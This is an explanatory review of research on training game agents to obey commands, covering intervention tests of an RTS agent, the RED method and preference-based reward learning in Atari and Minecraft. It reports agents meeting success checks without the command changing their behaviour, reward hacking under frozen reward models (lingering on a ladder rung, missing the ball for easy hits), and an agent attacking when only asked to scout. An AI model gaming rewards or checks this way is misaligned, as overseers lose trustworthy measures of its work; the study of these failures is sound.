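Leenders and colleagues ran an intervention test to find out whether a command changes anything. They froze the executor, removed the strategist and started every game with the same orders. Once the agent had a base, a barracks, at least four workers and at least one military unit, they issued either a reference set of orders (HOLD, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY) or the same set with one order replaced. They measured what happened over the next 300 ticks, or fewer if the game ended sooner. The test covered 134 games against three opponents.

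| Order | What they measured | Under reference orders | Under this order | Change, with 95% interval | Success rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | Workers added | 0.91 | 2.23 | +1.32 (from +1.00 to +1.68) | 0.82 |
| HEAVY | Proportion of new military units that are heavy | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (from +1.00 to +1.00) | 0.75 |
| RANGED | Proportion of new military units that are ranged | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (from +1.00 to +1.00) | 0.80 |
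| OFFENSE | Army position, from own base (0) to enemy base (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 | −0.006 (from −0.017 to +0.006) | 0.79 |
| HARASS | Proportion of workers in the enemy's half | 0.109 | 0.088 | −0.021 (from −0.067 to +0.023) | 0.79 |

HEAVY completely changed the composition of the new army. OFFENSE moved the army less than one hundredth of the distance between the bases, and in the wrong direction, though the interval includes zero. A player who ordered this agent to attack would have seen no effect on where the army went.

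The agent also obeyed HEAVY in a harder test, where obeying meant losing. Against coacAI, it won all eight games under LIGHT and lost all eight under HEAVY, but it still built the army it was told to build, which is what Xu and colleagues ask of an obedient agent.

However, HEAVY and OFFENSE differ in more than their criteria. A separate component of the network chose which type of military unit to produce, based only on the command. Leenders and colleagues trained this component directly on the requested types and built in a fixed preference for them. OFFENSE had no comparable mechanism. GROW is a fairer comparison because the component did not handle workers, and GROW still had a clear effect.

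The games against coacAI give the cleanest evidence because the two games in each pair were identical until the new order. The other two opponents act randomly from the start, so nearly all of their pairs had diverged before the order. The test also covers only one trained executor, and the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

### How a useless command reaches its target

Leenders and colleagues give three explanations for the gap between the success rates and the intervention test. One is that the success rate depends on the positions in which the strategist issues the command. The strategist can issue OFFENSE only when an army exists, and it often does so in positions where the criterion is easy to meet. In constructed positions with six units, the executor met the OFFENSE criterion in all eight attempts, but the army advanced just as far under every other posture order.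 In the intervention games against coacAI, which began soon after the opening, the executor met the criterion in none of eight.

An agent can also meet some criteria by doing what it would do without an order. An executor playing for the game reward tends to keep its workers at home, which satisfies ECON_ONLY. It also met the HARASS criterion in 15 of 22 attempts, although the order did not lead it to send more workers forward. The game reward may have contributed to the problem with posture, because it gave 0.6 for each attack on an enemy regardless of the order.

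The third explanation is a feedback loop. Choosing a command that changes nothing wins no more games than choosing the default, so training does little to reinforce that choice in the strategist. In the last tenth of training, OFFENSE appeared in only 3% of the strategist's plans against coacAI. With so few attempts, the program had little data for adjusting the multiplier.

In all of these cases the constraint worked as designed, and the criterion held after the command as often as required. But the designer wanted the command to cause the criterion to hold, and a success rate can't show whether it did.

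Robotics researchers have found the same gap. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within the robot's reach. Across four policies in simulation, 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts still went to the object named in the original instruction, and at most 13% went to the new one. If tested only with the original instruction, the same policies would have appeared to follow it. A simple classifier could identify the new target from the policies' internal activity, so that information had reached them.

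The result depends on the scenes a researcher picks. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that one of these policies, π0.5, could use a valid description to find a new target. But it also frequently grasped something when no object matched the instruction, and if only one action was feasible, it might perform that action regardless of the instruction. Similarly, giving an "attack" order in a position where any competent agent would attack doesn't show whether the agent is following the order.

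### Constraining the difference

Leenders and colleagues conclude that the objective can stay the same but the measurement has to change. The program would play on from the same position under OFFENSE and under another order and compare the results, instead of counting successes after OFFENSE. If the army advances in 80% of games under both, the difference is zero, and the multiplier rises until the order has an effect. They have not yet trained an agent this way.

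Measuring how much an order changes the agent's behavior seems a clear improvement, but the result depends on what the order is compared with. If attacking is the best move, a good agent attacks with or without the order, so comparing OFFENSE with no order would make it look disobedient. Comparing OFFENSE with DEFENSE avoids this problem. But if the constraint only requires a difference between the two, the agent can satisfy it by defending badly, for example by hiding the army in a corner after DEFENSE, without attacking any better after OFFENSE. The designer would also need to require a minimum success rate for each order.

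She would also have to choose what to compare. Comparing army positions was enough to show that OFFENSE was hardly an order to attack, because it didn't move the army. But an idle army could meet a training target based on position, just as it can pass the earlier distance test for "attack".

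## Can human demonstrations take the place of a reward for obeying?

A constraint on obedience doesn't need a handwritten test. Xu and colleagues require their agent to stay close to what people did when they received the same commands, so nobody has to define "attack". Their objective is

maximise *J*(π) subject to *K*(π, *D*) ≤ δ.

Here *J*(π) is the expected game return when the commander may give any command, *D* is the set of human records, *K* measures how far the policy's behaviour is from the behaviour in those records, and δ is the largest distance the designer accepts. If δ were as small as possible, the agent would copy the executors' mistakes along with their obedience. A larger δ lets the agent attack the dying unit where the human attacked the healthy one.

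For the distance they chose the imitation loss, which is the quantity that behaviour cloning minimises:

*L*(π) = average over the records of −log π(*a* | *o*, *c*),

where *a* is the action the person took on seeing *o* and receiving command *c*. If the policy gives the person's action a probability of 50%, the loss for that step is 0.69. If it gives 5%, the loss is 3.0.

As Leenders and colleagues point out, this measures obedience only indirectly. It is also averaged over all commands, so the agent can make up for ignoring one command by copying people closely under the others. Xu and colleagues accept a loss up to 10% higher than that of a pure copy of human play. Suppose the pure copy has a loss of 3 under every command, so the limit is 3.3, and a tenth of the recorded steps fall under "attack". The agent's loss under "attack" could then double to 6, since 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3. At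 a loss of 6, the agent typically gives the human's action a twentieth of the probability that the copy gave it.

### Practising without commands

Training an agent on random commands would teach it to ignore commands, even though such training seems to suit an agent that must follow any command. Random commands contradict each other, and an agent that carries them out tends to lose, so the game reward would favour ignoring them. Commands from a model that imitates human commanders are more sensible, but they include the commanders' mistakes, which could keep the agent from discovering strong strategies.

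Xu and colleagues therefore dropped commands from this part of training. The agent learns to win with its command input set to "no command" and learns to obey from the human records alone. They also trained versions of the agent under random and human-like commands. Both versions won about as often with random commands as with none, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that these agents ignored their commands.

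Training without commands opens a loophole, which the paper acknowledges. The people in the records always had a command, but the agent practises winning without one. A network could therefore satisfy both parts of the objective by learning two unrelated ways to play, playing well when it has no command and copying a mediocre human when it has one. Nothing in the objective would improve its play under commands.

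They rely on both players sharing one set of network weights, so that skill learned without commands may carry over to play with commands. This often happens when one network learns several tasks, though they say the theory behind it remains an open problem. For comparison, they also built a two-player version with two separate networks, called Switch.

### The two phases of RED

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to subtract the imitation loss, multiplied by a weight β, from the game return and train on both. Xu and colleagues tried this with a fixed β and called the result Joint. They were concerned that the two training signals can interfere because the positions in the human records differ from those the agent reaches in its own games.

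RED keeps the two signals apart. It starts from a behaviour-cloned copy of the human executors, because reinforcement learning from scratch failed completely, and then repeats two phases 40 times:

1. In the reinforcement learning phase, the agent plays about 3.3 million steps without commands, and the training algorithm adjusts it to win more often. The human records play no part.
2. In the cloning phase, the agent trains on the human records, with their commands, and on an equal amount of play from games it has won itself, which carry the label "no command".

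The human records bring the agent's behaviour under commands back towards what people did, and its own wins keep it from forgetting how to play well alone. Over the whole run, the agent plays about 131 million steps, roughly 200 times the number in the human training records.

RED has no multiplier to enforce the constraint. Instead, the designer controls the imitation loss through the mix of data in the cloning phase. Xu and colleagues say that more of the agent's own play raises the loss, but their results don't consistently show this. The loss on held-out games was 3.15 with twice as much of the agent's own play as human play, and 2.92 when they reduced the human play to a quarter of the agent's own.

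Xu and colleagues also suspect that play under commands will improve in positions that an agent good at winning often reaches. These positions tend to be close to a win. Strong human players with aggressive commanders reached similar ones, so what the agent learned about winning can carry over there. Timid or biased commanders led their armies into positions the agent rarely reaches, and there its play should stay closer to the human's.

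### Win rates under five commanders

To test the policies, Xu and colleagues used the game's medium-strength built-in opponent, which picks one type of army unit at random and keeps producing it. They then wrote a helpful commander that has access to the opponent's choice despite the fog. Against swordmen, for example, it tells the agent to mine, build peasants until there are six, build a stable, and build cavalry until there are five. It then leaves the agent to fight on its own. Against catapults it sends no commands, because the policies did best when left alone.

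The adversarial commander does the reverse and always orders the units that fare worst against the enemy's units. A third commander gives random commands, and a fourth is a neural network that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate the human commanders. Each figure in the table is a win percentage from 1,200 test games, repeated over three random seeds.

| Commands | Plain RL | Inverse RL | Switch | Joint | RED |
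|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 89.3 | 57.3 | 78.7 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| None | 57.5 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 51.8 | 57.8 |
| Random | 53.3 | 47.9 | 12.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| Imitated human | 43.6 | 48.9 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Adversarial | 15.9 | 35.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

When given no commands, RED performs as well as plain RL, a policy that started from the same imitation of human players and then trained only to win. RED beats every other policy when the commands are helpful.

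The comparison with Switch shows that skill did carry over. Under random commands, Switch plays as a pure copy of the human executors and wins 12.3% of its games, while RED wins 29.8%. The helpful commands also gave Switch a smaller boost than RED, even though Switch switches to its strong player as soon as the commands stop.

The case for alternating the two phases is weaker than it looks from the table. When Xu and colleagues let β change during training, Joint won 93.7% of games under helpful commands and 57.7% without commands. RED with a similar adjustable weight won 93.1% and 61.2%. Alternating still improved the agent's play without commands, but it no longer gave an advantage under helpful commands.

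### The reward that inverse reinforcement learning found

The inverse reinforcement learning baseline is the nearest thing in these experiments to a real command reward. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability *D* that a person rather than the agent chose a given action in a given position under a given command. The agent then earns a reward of

log *D* − log(1 − *D*),

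which is 0 if the discriminator can't tell and 2.2 if it is 90% sure that the action is human. If this worked, the agent would earn reward under "attack" for acting as people do when they hear "attack". Xu and colleagues rescaled this reward, limited it to between −1 and 1, multiplied it by a small weight and added it to the game reward.

The resulting agent played poorly and disobeyed commands. It won about as often with random commands as with none. In the test of building commands, it produced a dragon on request only 1.8% of the time, compared with 88.8% for RED. Xu and colleagues suspect that the method failed to recover a good reward because the human play was too flawed, and possibly too scarce for such a complex game.

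The set-up makes it hard to blame the demonstrations alone. The agent in the table used a weight of 0.001, so over a 150-step game the learned reward could add at most 0.15, while turning a loss into a win adds 2. This was the best of the three weights tested. At 0.01 the learned reward could add up to 1.5, yet commands still had little effect on the agent, which won 30.1% of games with random commands and 33.7% with none. Increasing the weight mostly made the agent play worse.

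This agent practised under commands from the imitated human commander because its reward depends on having a command. RED also came to ignore commands when it trained that way, so the failure may come partly from the training commands.Ests of one algorithm with three weights are also weak evidence for giving up on learned rewards for "attack".

### What a falling win rate shows

Outside the building test, Xu and colleagues inferred obedience mainly from win rates, since an agent that follows orders closely should win less often when the orders get worse. They also mixed increasing proportions of random commands into the games. The win rates of RED, Joint and Switch fell as the proportion rose, while those of the other two policies did not fall in the same way.

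An obedient agent loses more games under bad orders, but an agent can also lose more games for reasons unrelated to obedience, so the extra losses don't prove that it obeys. Xu and colleagues ran a test that shows this, although they don't draw the conclusion. They replaced every word in the helpful commands with the placeholder that the network receives for words it doesn't know, which left nothing to obey. This table shows how many percentage points each kind of command added to or subtracted from the win rate without commands.

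| Commands | RED | Plain RL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +34.8 | +31.8 |
| Random | −28.0 | −4.2 |
| Unknown words only | −33.1 | −1.2 |
| Adversarial | −56.9 | −41.6 |

Meaningless commands hurt RED's play at least as much as random ones did, probably because of how RED trains. All of its own wins are labelled "no command" and none of the human records are, so any text at all may push the network towards weaker, more human play. The drop under random commands could therefore occur even if RED had not learned what any of them mean.

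The contrast between helpful and adversarial commands is much better evidence. These commands differ only in what they tell the agent to build, yet RED won 92.6% of games with helpful commands and 0.9% with adversarial ones. Damaging the helpful commands also lowered the win rate, to 77.9% when the words were in the wrong order and 56.7% when random words replaced half of them. RED clearly responds to the content of building commands.

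Plain RL is harder to classify because it responds to some commands, although Xu and colleagues label it "command-ignorant". Random commands barely affect its results, but it gains about 32 points from helpful commands, nearly as much as RED, and loses about 42 under adversarial ones. The weak tendency to follow commands that it kept from the human copy is evidently strong enough to decide many games when the commander keeps asking for the same unit.

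The win rate under random commands is ambiguous in another way. Xu and colleagues want it to be well below the win rate without commands, which would indicate obedience, but above Switch's, which would indicate better play within the orders. RED's 29.8% meets both conditions. With the adjustable weight, it rose to 37.6%, which could mean that the agent carries out its orders more skilfully or that it disregards more of them. They interpret a win rate of 53.3% as disobedience, but there is no particular threshold that separates skilful obedience from disobedience.

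### Does RED obey "attack"?

The helpful and adversarial commanders order mining, construction and the production of units, but never an attack, and they stop giving commands before most of the fighting. The direct measure of obedience also covers only building. So the best evidence that RED follows commands comes from commands that a designer could have rewarded with a simple count.

The main quantitative evidence on "attack" is that RED's actions differ most from recorded human actions under the commands "attack" and "defend". Xu and colleagues see these differences as improvements, which fits their expectation that winning habits carry over to aggressive play. But the data are equally consistent with RED disobeying the commands.

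This is because Xu and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if both the type of action and its target exactly match what the person did with one of the units. If the person hit a healthy swordman, it counts as a disagreement whether RED would hit the dying one beside it or send the unit off to mine. Scoring the type of action separately from its target would help tell these cases apart. If RED nearly always chose to attack when people attacked, but picked other enemies, it would be much more plausible that the disagreements were improvements.

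The imitation loss is the constraint in the objective, but it isn't a reliable measure of obedience either. Xu and colleagues warn that it can be "a very misleading signal" of whether the agent follows commands, because a lower loss doesn't always come with more accurate predictions. When they reduced the share of the agent's own games in the cloning phase from two-thirds to a half, the loss fell slightly, from 3.15 to 3.13, but accuracy also fell, from 68.9% to 68.5%. These differences are tiny, but a designer who relied on the loss would think the agent had moved closer to human behaviour when it had become slightly worse at predicting it.

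### Thirty students rank the policies

People can judge obedience to "attack" without a formula, so Xu and colleagues asked 30 student volunteers to try RED, Switch, Joint and plain RL. The students played with each policy, in shuffled order, and could type anything they liked. They also had a list of 17 basic commands to start from, which included "attack" and "defend", but 13 were orders to build something. Once the students felt familiar with the policies, they ranked them from 1 (best) by how well each policy followed commands.

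| Policy | Average rank for obedience |
|---|---|
| RED | 2.3 |
| Switch | 2.4 |
| Joint | 2.5 |
| Plain RL | 2.8 |

The order is what Xu and colleagues hoped for, but the differences are small. Random ranking would give every policy an average rank of about 2.5. Xu and colleagues report no significance test. A Friedman test, which checks whether rankings differ by more than chance would produce, gives a p-value of about 0.47 for these averages. If all the students had ranked at random, differences at least this large would appear in nearly half of such studies.

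The four policies received almost equal numbers of first-place votes. Xu and colleagues suspect that the order of the policies affected the vote, because students often spent a long time on the first one while they learned the game and may have come to favour it. They suggest that a practice round with a separate policy would have been better. RED received more second-place votes than the others, and plain RL received the most last-place votes.

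In the second stage, each student played two games with each policy and tried to win. Students could turn off the fog for themselves, but not for the agent. RED won clearly more often than Switch and Joint, and about as often as plain RL. Xu and colleagues think plain RL did well because it often ignored the students and played to win. If so, the students were only slightly better than chance at noticing this, although the ranking was meant to have them notice it.

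### Towers and dragons

One game from the study shows how obedience can be useful. Several students wanted to build dragons because they sounded powerful. But dragons are expensive, so a player who starts with them has only a few when the enemy first attacks. Agents trained to win therefore tend to build spearmen, swordmen or cavalry instead.

One student noticed that the built-in opponent quickly sends out a small army, and that the danger is mostly in the first two waves. Xu and colleagues describe how he or she used this with RED:

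1. The student repeated "build a guard tower" at every step. One peasant built tower after tower while the others went on mining.
2. The student then ordered a workshop and, once it stood, dragons. Enemy units attacked in the meantime, but the towers held them off.
3. With four dragons ready, the student typed "scout the map". The dragons flew around until they found the enemy, then attacked and won the game.

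Xu and colleagues argue that pure reinforcement learning would have trouble finding this plan, because producing cheaper units is a more direct way to win. The person supplied a strategy the agent would not have chosen, and the agent filled in sensible details, such as placing the towers close together so they could support each other.

Steps 1 and 2 are again building commands, which RED has been shown to follow. In step 3, the student asked only for scouting, but RED attacked. The attack was surely welcome here, but a player who wanted to look at the enemy's base without starting a fight would have typed the same words, and RED would have gone beyond its orders.

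### Later work with RED

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) reused RED's trained model in SAMA, a system presented in *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They split the player's units between two agents, let the built-in opponent use two types of army unit, and retrained RED's model for this version of MiniRTS. They also replaced the commander with a language model, GPT-4, which reads a description of the position and gives each agent an order. SAMA won nearly as many games as RED did when a script that knew the enemy's units gave RED helpful commands.

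SAMA has no "attack" command. The language model may order the agents only to mine, construct a building or produce a number of units, and it is instructed not to consider how the units attack. After the opening, it stops giving orders and the agents fight on their own, as agents did under Xu and colleagues' helpful commander.

This restriction makes success easy to check, and Li and colleagues had the language model write the checks as short Python programs. The checks can still be wrong, as in the program they print for orders such as "build 4 spearman", which reports success as soon as one new spearman appears. To test obedience in general, they mixed random orders into the game and watched the win rate fall. Xu and colleagues used the same indirect test, so both results are open to the same doubt.

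No independent replication of RED seems to have been published. The released software, *Code for Paper Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, includes trained copies of RED and the baselines, scripts that measure win rates under each commander, and a page for playing against the built-in opponent. Its instructions don't cover training, but an intervention test wouldn't require training. A researcher could run the same game twice up to the moment two armies meet, type "attack" in one copy and "defend" in the other, and see whether RED's army behaves differently.

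## Can a reward for obeying be learned from human judgements?

People can often recognise a good attack even if they can't define one. A designer can show them two clips of an agent playing under the command "attack", ask which attack is better, and fit a reward function to many such answers. The judges don't have to be good players.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents in this way by repeating four steps:

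1. The agent plays, and a program cuts short clips from its games.
2. A judge watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or rejects the pair as impossible to compare.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict the judge's answers.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's output instead of a game score.

The reward model gives every step of a clip a number. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is

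exp(*R*(A)) / (exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))).

This is the same Bradley–Terry formula, but it uses the total reward over a clip instead of a single score. To reward obedience to a command, the reward model would also need the command as an input.

Suppose the command is "attack". In clip A the cavalry finish off the dying swordsman, and in clip B they ride back and forth. An early reward model gives A a total of 0.2 and B a total of 1.2, so it predicts a 27% probability that the judge will prefer A. The judge picks A, so the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.3, and training raises the rewards for the steps in A and lowers those for the steps in B. Once the totals are 2 for A and 0 for B, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

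Comparisons between clips do not determine the zero point of the learned reward. If the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward at every step changes none of the predicted preferences, so the judgements can show that one attack is better than another without showing whether either obeyed the command. Ibarz and colleagues simply rescaled the learned reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A designer who wants to combine it with the game reward still has to decide how much weight to give obedience. The judges also need to agree on what a good attack looks like, since their preferences can cancel out if they have different attacks in mind.

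### Examples of completed instructions

Bahdanau and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on examples of completed instructions instead of comparisons. The designer collects game states that fulfil an instruction, rather than writing a rule to recognise them, and a classifier learns to distinguish these examples from the states the agent reaches. The agent earns reward when the classifier labels its state as one of the examples.

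*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) explains that Fu and colleagues (2019) used inverse reinforcement learning with a reward function that takes the instruction as an input. Such methods usually assume that a person picks each course of action with a probability proportional to exp(*R*), where *R* is its total reward under the instruction. They then search for the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

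The command "attack" fits neither method well. The classifier needs states that show a command has been completed, and no single state shows that for "attack". It could take whole clips as input, but then someone must decide which clips count as completed attacks. The inverse method relies on people choosing better actions more often than worse ones, and flawed human play may be why Xu and colleagues' version failed on MiniRTS.

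### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues hid the score of nine Atari games from their agents. Each agent first imitated an expert game tester and then trained on a reward model fitted to at most 6,800 comparisons. The method beat pure imitation in seven games and reached superhuman play in two, Pong and Enduro. The tester lost at Pong by an average of 8 points, while a trained agent won by 19. Xu and colleagues want the same kind of improvement in agents that follow commands.

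However, most of the comparisons came from a program that looked up the true score, and a command like "attack" has no such score. In a smaller set of runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made the comparisons instead. Their answers worked about as well as the program's in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Human error explains part of this, since 5% to 10% of the judges' answers were mistakes. The judges also tried to steer the agent, although they were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

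Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents on finished reward models without collecting any more judgements. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. They found persistent reward hacking only with these frozen models. When judging continued during training, the judges could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common.

### The ladder and the window

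*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes what agents did in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must get past a ladder to reach a key, but it went to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window when it should have jumped up to the window to catch a suspect.

Their explanation is that judges look ahead. A clip that ends on the top rung seems better than one that ends on the ground, because the key is now closer. The fitting procedure assumes that judges count only what happens within the clip, so it attributes the preference to the top rung itself. The agent then earns reward for every step it spends there. (The agent in Private Eye sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues treat as a separate fault: the reward model seems to have rewarded near misses.)

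They reduce the problem to three states. This version uses invented numbers.

| State | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | −1 | 5 |
| Goal | 100 | 100 |

The agent needs 100 steps on average to get from the start to the halfway state. It can then stay there or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the start. If it always moves on, a round trip takes 102 steps and earns 99 in true reward, or 0.97 per step. The same behaviour earns 1.03 per step in learned reward, but staying halfway earns 5. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stays halfway and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

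Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this kind of example, even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. They also prove that if judges look ahead and compare single moves from the same state, the learned reward ranks states only by how promising they are. If judges compare longer clips, the learned reward mixes promise with true reward. The researchers expect similar problems in any environment where the agent can't often return to the rewarding states but can linger in promising ones that earn little.

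MiniRTS fits this description because a game can be won only once, but an army can stand outside the enemy's town hall until the step limit. Suppose judges like clips that end with the army there, and the reward model gives the agent 0.05 for each step in that position. The agent then earns 5 by waiting for 100 steps, but only 1 by destroying the town hall, which ends the game.

### When the order is itself a means

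Players usually attack in order to win, but Xu and colleagues want the agent to obey the command "attack" even when doing so hurts its chances of winning. Obedience therefore partly requires the agent to treat attacking as an end in itself.

Judges may think about winning when they should be thinking about the order. If they compare two responses to the needless "retreat" order, they may prefer the army that fights on and wins, which would train the reward model to reward disobedience. They still have to consider winning, though, because it is the reason to prefer attacking the dying unit over attacking the healthy one.

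A designer could ask judges two separate questions, first whether each clip obeys the command and then, if both do, which shows better play. Answers to the first question would also provide the zero point that comparisons lack. Ibarz and colleagues' experience suggests that some judges would still confuse the two.

### Teaching a style

Some of the work closest to the command "attack" concerns style, meaning how an agent does something rather than whether it succeeds. Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) argue in *Acting with Style* that a style is much easier to recognise than to describe mathematically. They tried to let game designers teach an agent a style by choosing between clips.

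Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes an experiment in which an agent had to move around two walls to reach a goal. The agent had learned to take the shortest path, dragging along the walls. The researchers acted as the designer and picked the clips with a more central path. They got the behaviour they wanted after 50 comparisons. So few were enough partly because the agent could already do the task and only had to learn the style.

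The learned style reward caused trouble when its weight was too high. In one run, the agent went to the point farthest from the walls and ignored the goal. Microsoft Research made two changes:

- It added the style reward in potential-based form. Exact shaping of this kind can't change the best policy, so an agent that trained for long enough should return to the walls.
- It let the designer set a minimum task reward. A program raises the weight on style while the agent is above the minimum and lowers it when performance drops. With the minimum at the agent's starting level, the path barely changed, and lower minimums moved it farther from the walls.

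The second change reverses Xu and colleagues' constraint by setting a minimum win rate instead of a minimum level of obedience. The program would then reduce the weight on obedience whenever following the player's orders pushed the win rate below that minimum.

This was a toy task, with no user study of working designers. The researchers could also check the style simply by measuring the average distance from the walls.

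In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), users give more informative answers than a choice between clips by asking for more or less of a named quality, such as a softer step. The agent's developers first rank about 200 clips for each quality, and a network learns to score how strongly a clip shows it. A second network learns a reward function for any combination of target scores. The user can then adjust the targets until the behaviour looks right.

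Guan and colleagues tested nine qualities in four simulated control tasks: a walking robot, a lifting arm, a car changing lanes and a crawling snake. They drew 20 target behaviours for each task. The best version of their method needed an average of 2.5 to 4.2 pieces of feedback when it succeeded. Learning from comparisons needed between 85 and 162 in three of the tasks and almost always failed on the snake. Their method was less reliable near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement.

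A player might use such a system to ask for a bolder attack, or one with fewer losses. The developers would first have to name those qualities and rank clips of battles by them. The scores would measure how the army attacks, but a designer would still have to decide which scores count as an attack at all.

### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

The BASALT contests set vague tasks in Minecraft, a full-scale game. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) set out a plan in which teams would receive a plain-English description and no reward function, and people who had read the same description would judge the results. The four tasks were to find a cave, build a beautiful waterfall and line up a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the village's style. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset for these tasks, stresses that an agent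 needs human feedback or data even to identify the task.

*Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams used very different methods and performed about equally well. But the 2021 judges called 80% of comparisons a draw, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), an account of the 2022 contest.

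In 2022, the organisers collected 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 paid judges. Each judge had to pass a test of Minecraft knowledge and justify every answer, and the organisers threw out 417 poor answers. Draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. The organisers converted the comparisons into ratings, much like those in chess, and averaged these ratings over the four tasks.

| Player | Average rating |
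|---|---|
| Two expert humans | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 |
| Behaviour cloning baseline | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

People could clearly rank players on tasks that nobody had written a formula for, so they could probably do the same for "attack". Training agents on such judgements was less successful. KAIROS and KABasalt learned rewards from human preferences, and both finished slightly below the baseline that only imitated people. GoUp won by combining learned image detectors with handwritten scripts, including fixed routines for building walls and doors.

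This is weak evidence against learned rewards. The two teams were very close to the baseline, and the rules allowed them at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one graphics processor. KABasalt also had to spend much of its effort making incompatible software work together. The result is from 2022, and the agents available now are far more capable.

### Vague instructions and imperfect teachers

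The behaviour recorded after a command can show what the command meant. Hwang and colleagues use this in *Masked IRL*, where a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If the user says only "Stay away", a language model compares the user's demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, the model rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop".

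A language model then lists which parts of the state matter for that instruction. Training penalises the reward function if its output changes when the irrelevant parts change. This keeps it from learning accidental patterns, such as a person standing on the left in every demonstration.

The rewritten instructions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. With clear instructions, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a reward model that just took the instruction as an input. Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on 1,200 demonstrations with a real robot arm, but not in a game.

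A designer could apply the idea to the MiniRTS records, relabelling an "attack" command as "attack the archers with cavalry" if that is what the executor did. The label could be wrong if the executor misunderstood the commander. The robot's instructions were also missing only a word or two, and there were three possible objects, whereas "attack" leaves at least six details unspecified. When a player types "attack" in a new game, there is also no demonstration to go with it.

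The people who supply the behaviour may also still be learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study this case mathematically, without experiments on people. They first assume only that the learner's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. An observer can then work out the best action, but in general nothing more. Someone who always attacks the same target may think the other targets are worthless or just as good, and their choices would look the same either way.

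The observer can learn more from a person who keeps making mistakes in a regular way. Suppose people choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(*R*), where *R* is its reward, and their estimates of *R* improve over time. If they eventually choose one target 60% of the time and another 30%, the rewards differ by log 2 ≈ 0.7. A designer who knows only which target people favour when told to "attack" can't tell how much reward is lost by choosing another, and so can't weigh obedience against winning. It is not known whether MiniRTS players make mistakes in such a regular way.

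Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from the fact that teachers can't attend to everything at once. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but forget about the people nearby. Their method has three steps:

1. The program uses the demonstrations to sort features of the task into well taught, neglected and irrelevant.
2. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones hardly matter.
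3. It asks the person to compare pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features, and can tell the person which features to look at.

In simulations with a robot arm, the resulting behaviour scored 13.0% higher after five answers than with standard questions, and 30.8% higher in the best case. In a study with 12 people, both the better questions and the explanations improved the learned reward. When only one feature was neglected in the simulations, though, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then fell, because people who look at a single feature reveal nothing about how to balance it against the rest.

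This approach seems promising for "attack". A program could show a person two attacks that differ mainly in how many losses the army accepts, then two that differ in the choice of target. It would have to ask about them before the game, since a MiniRTS agent can't ask questions during play. Merker and colleagues also assume that the designer has a list of candidate features and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, which is much more likely to hold for carrying a mug than for fighting a battle.

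### What the judging would cost

Ibarz and colleagues used clips of about 1.7 seconds and estimated that judges compared 750 pairs an hour. At that rate, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. The clips covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the reward model scored the rest. The method's main attraction is that a few hours of judging can guide millions of steps of training.

A clip of 1.7 seconds may be too short to show whether an attack is good. If each clip lasted a minute, watching 6,800 pairs would take 227 hours. Whole ten-minute games would take almost 2,300 hours, and a choice between two games would still give at most one bit of information. Short clips take less time to watch, but judges have to guess how the attack will turn out, and that kind of guessing led to the reward for the top rung.

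The number of judgements needed also depends on how well people can judge obedience. In Xu and colleagues' study, 30 students ranked the policies for obedience barely better than chance. A judge who is right 55% of the time gives about a hundredth as much information per answer as one who is right 95% of the time. However, the students ranked whole policies after free play, and it should be easier to compare two clips that start from the same position under a stated command.

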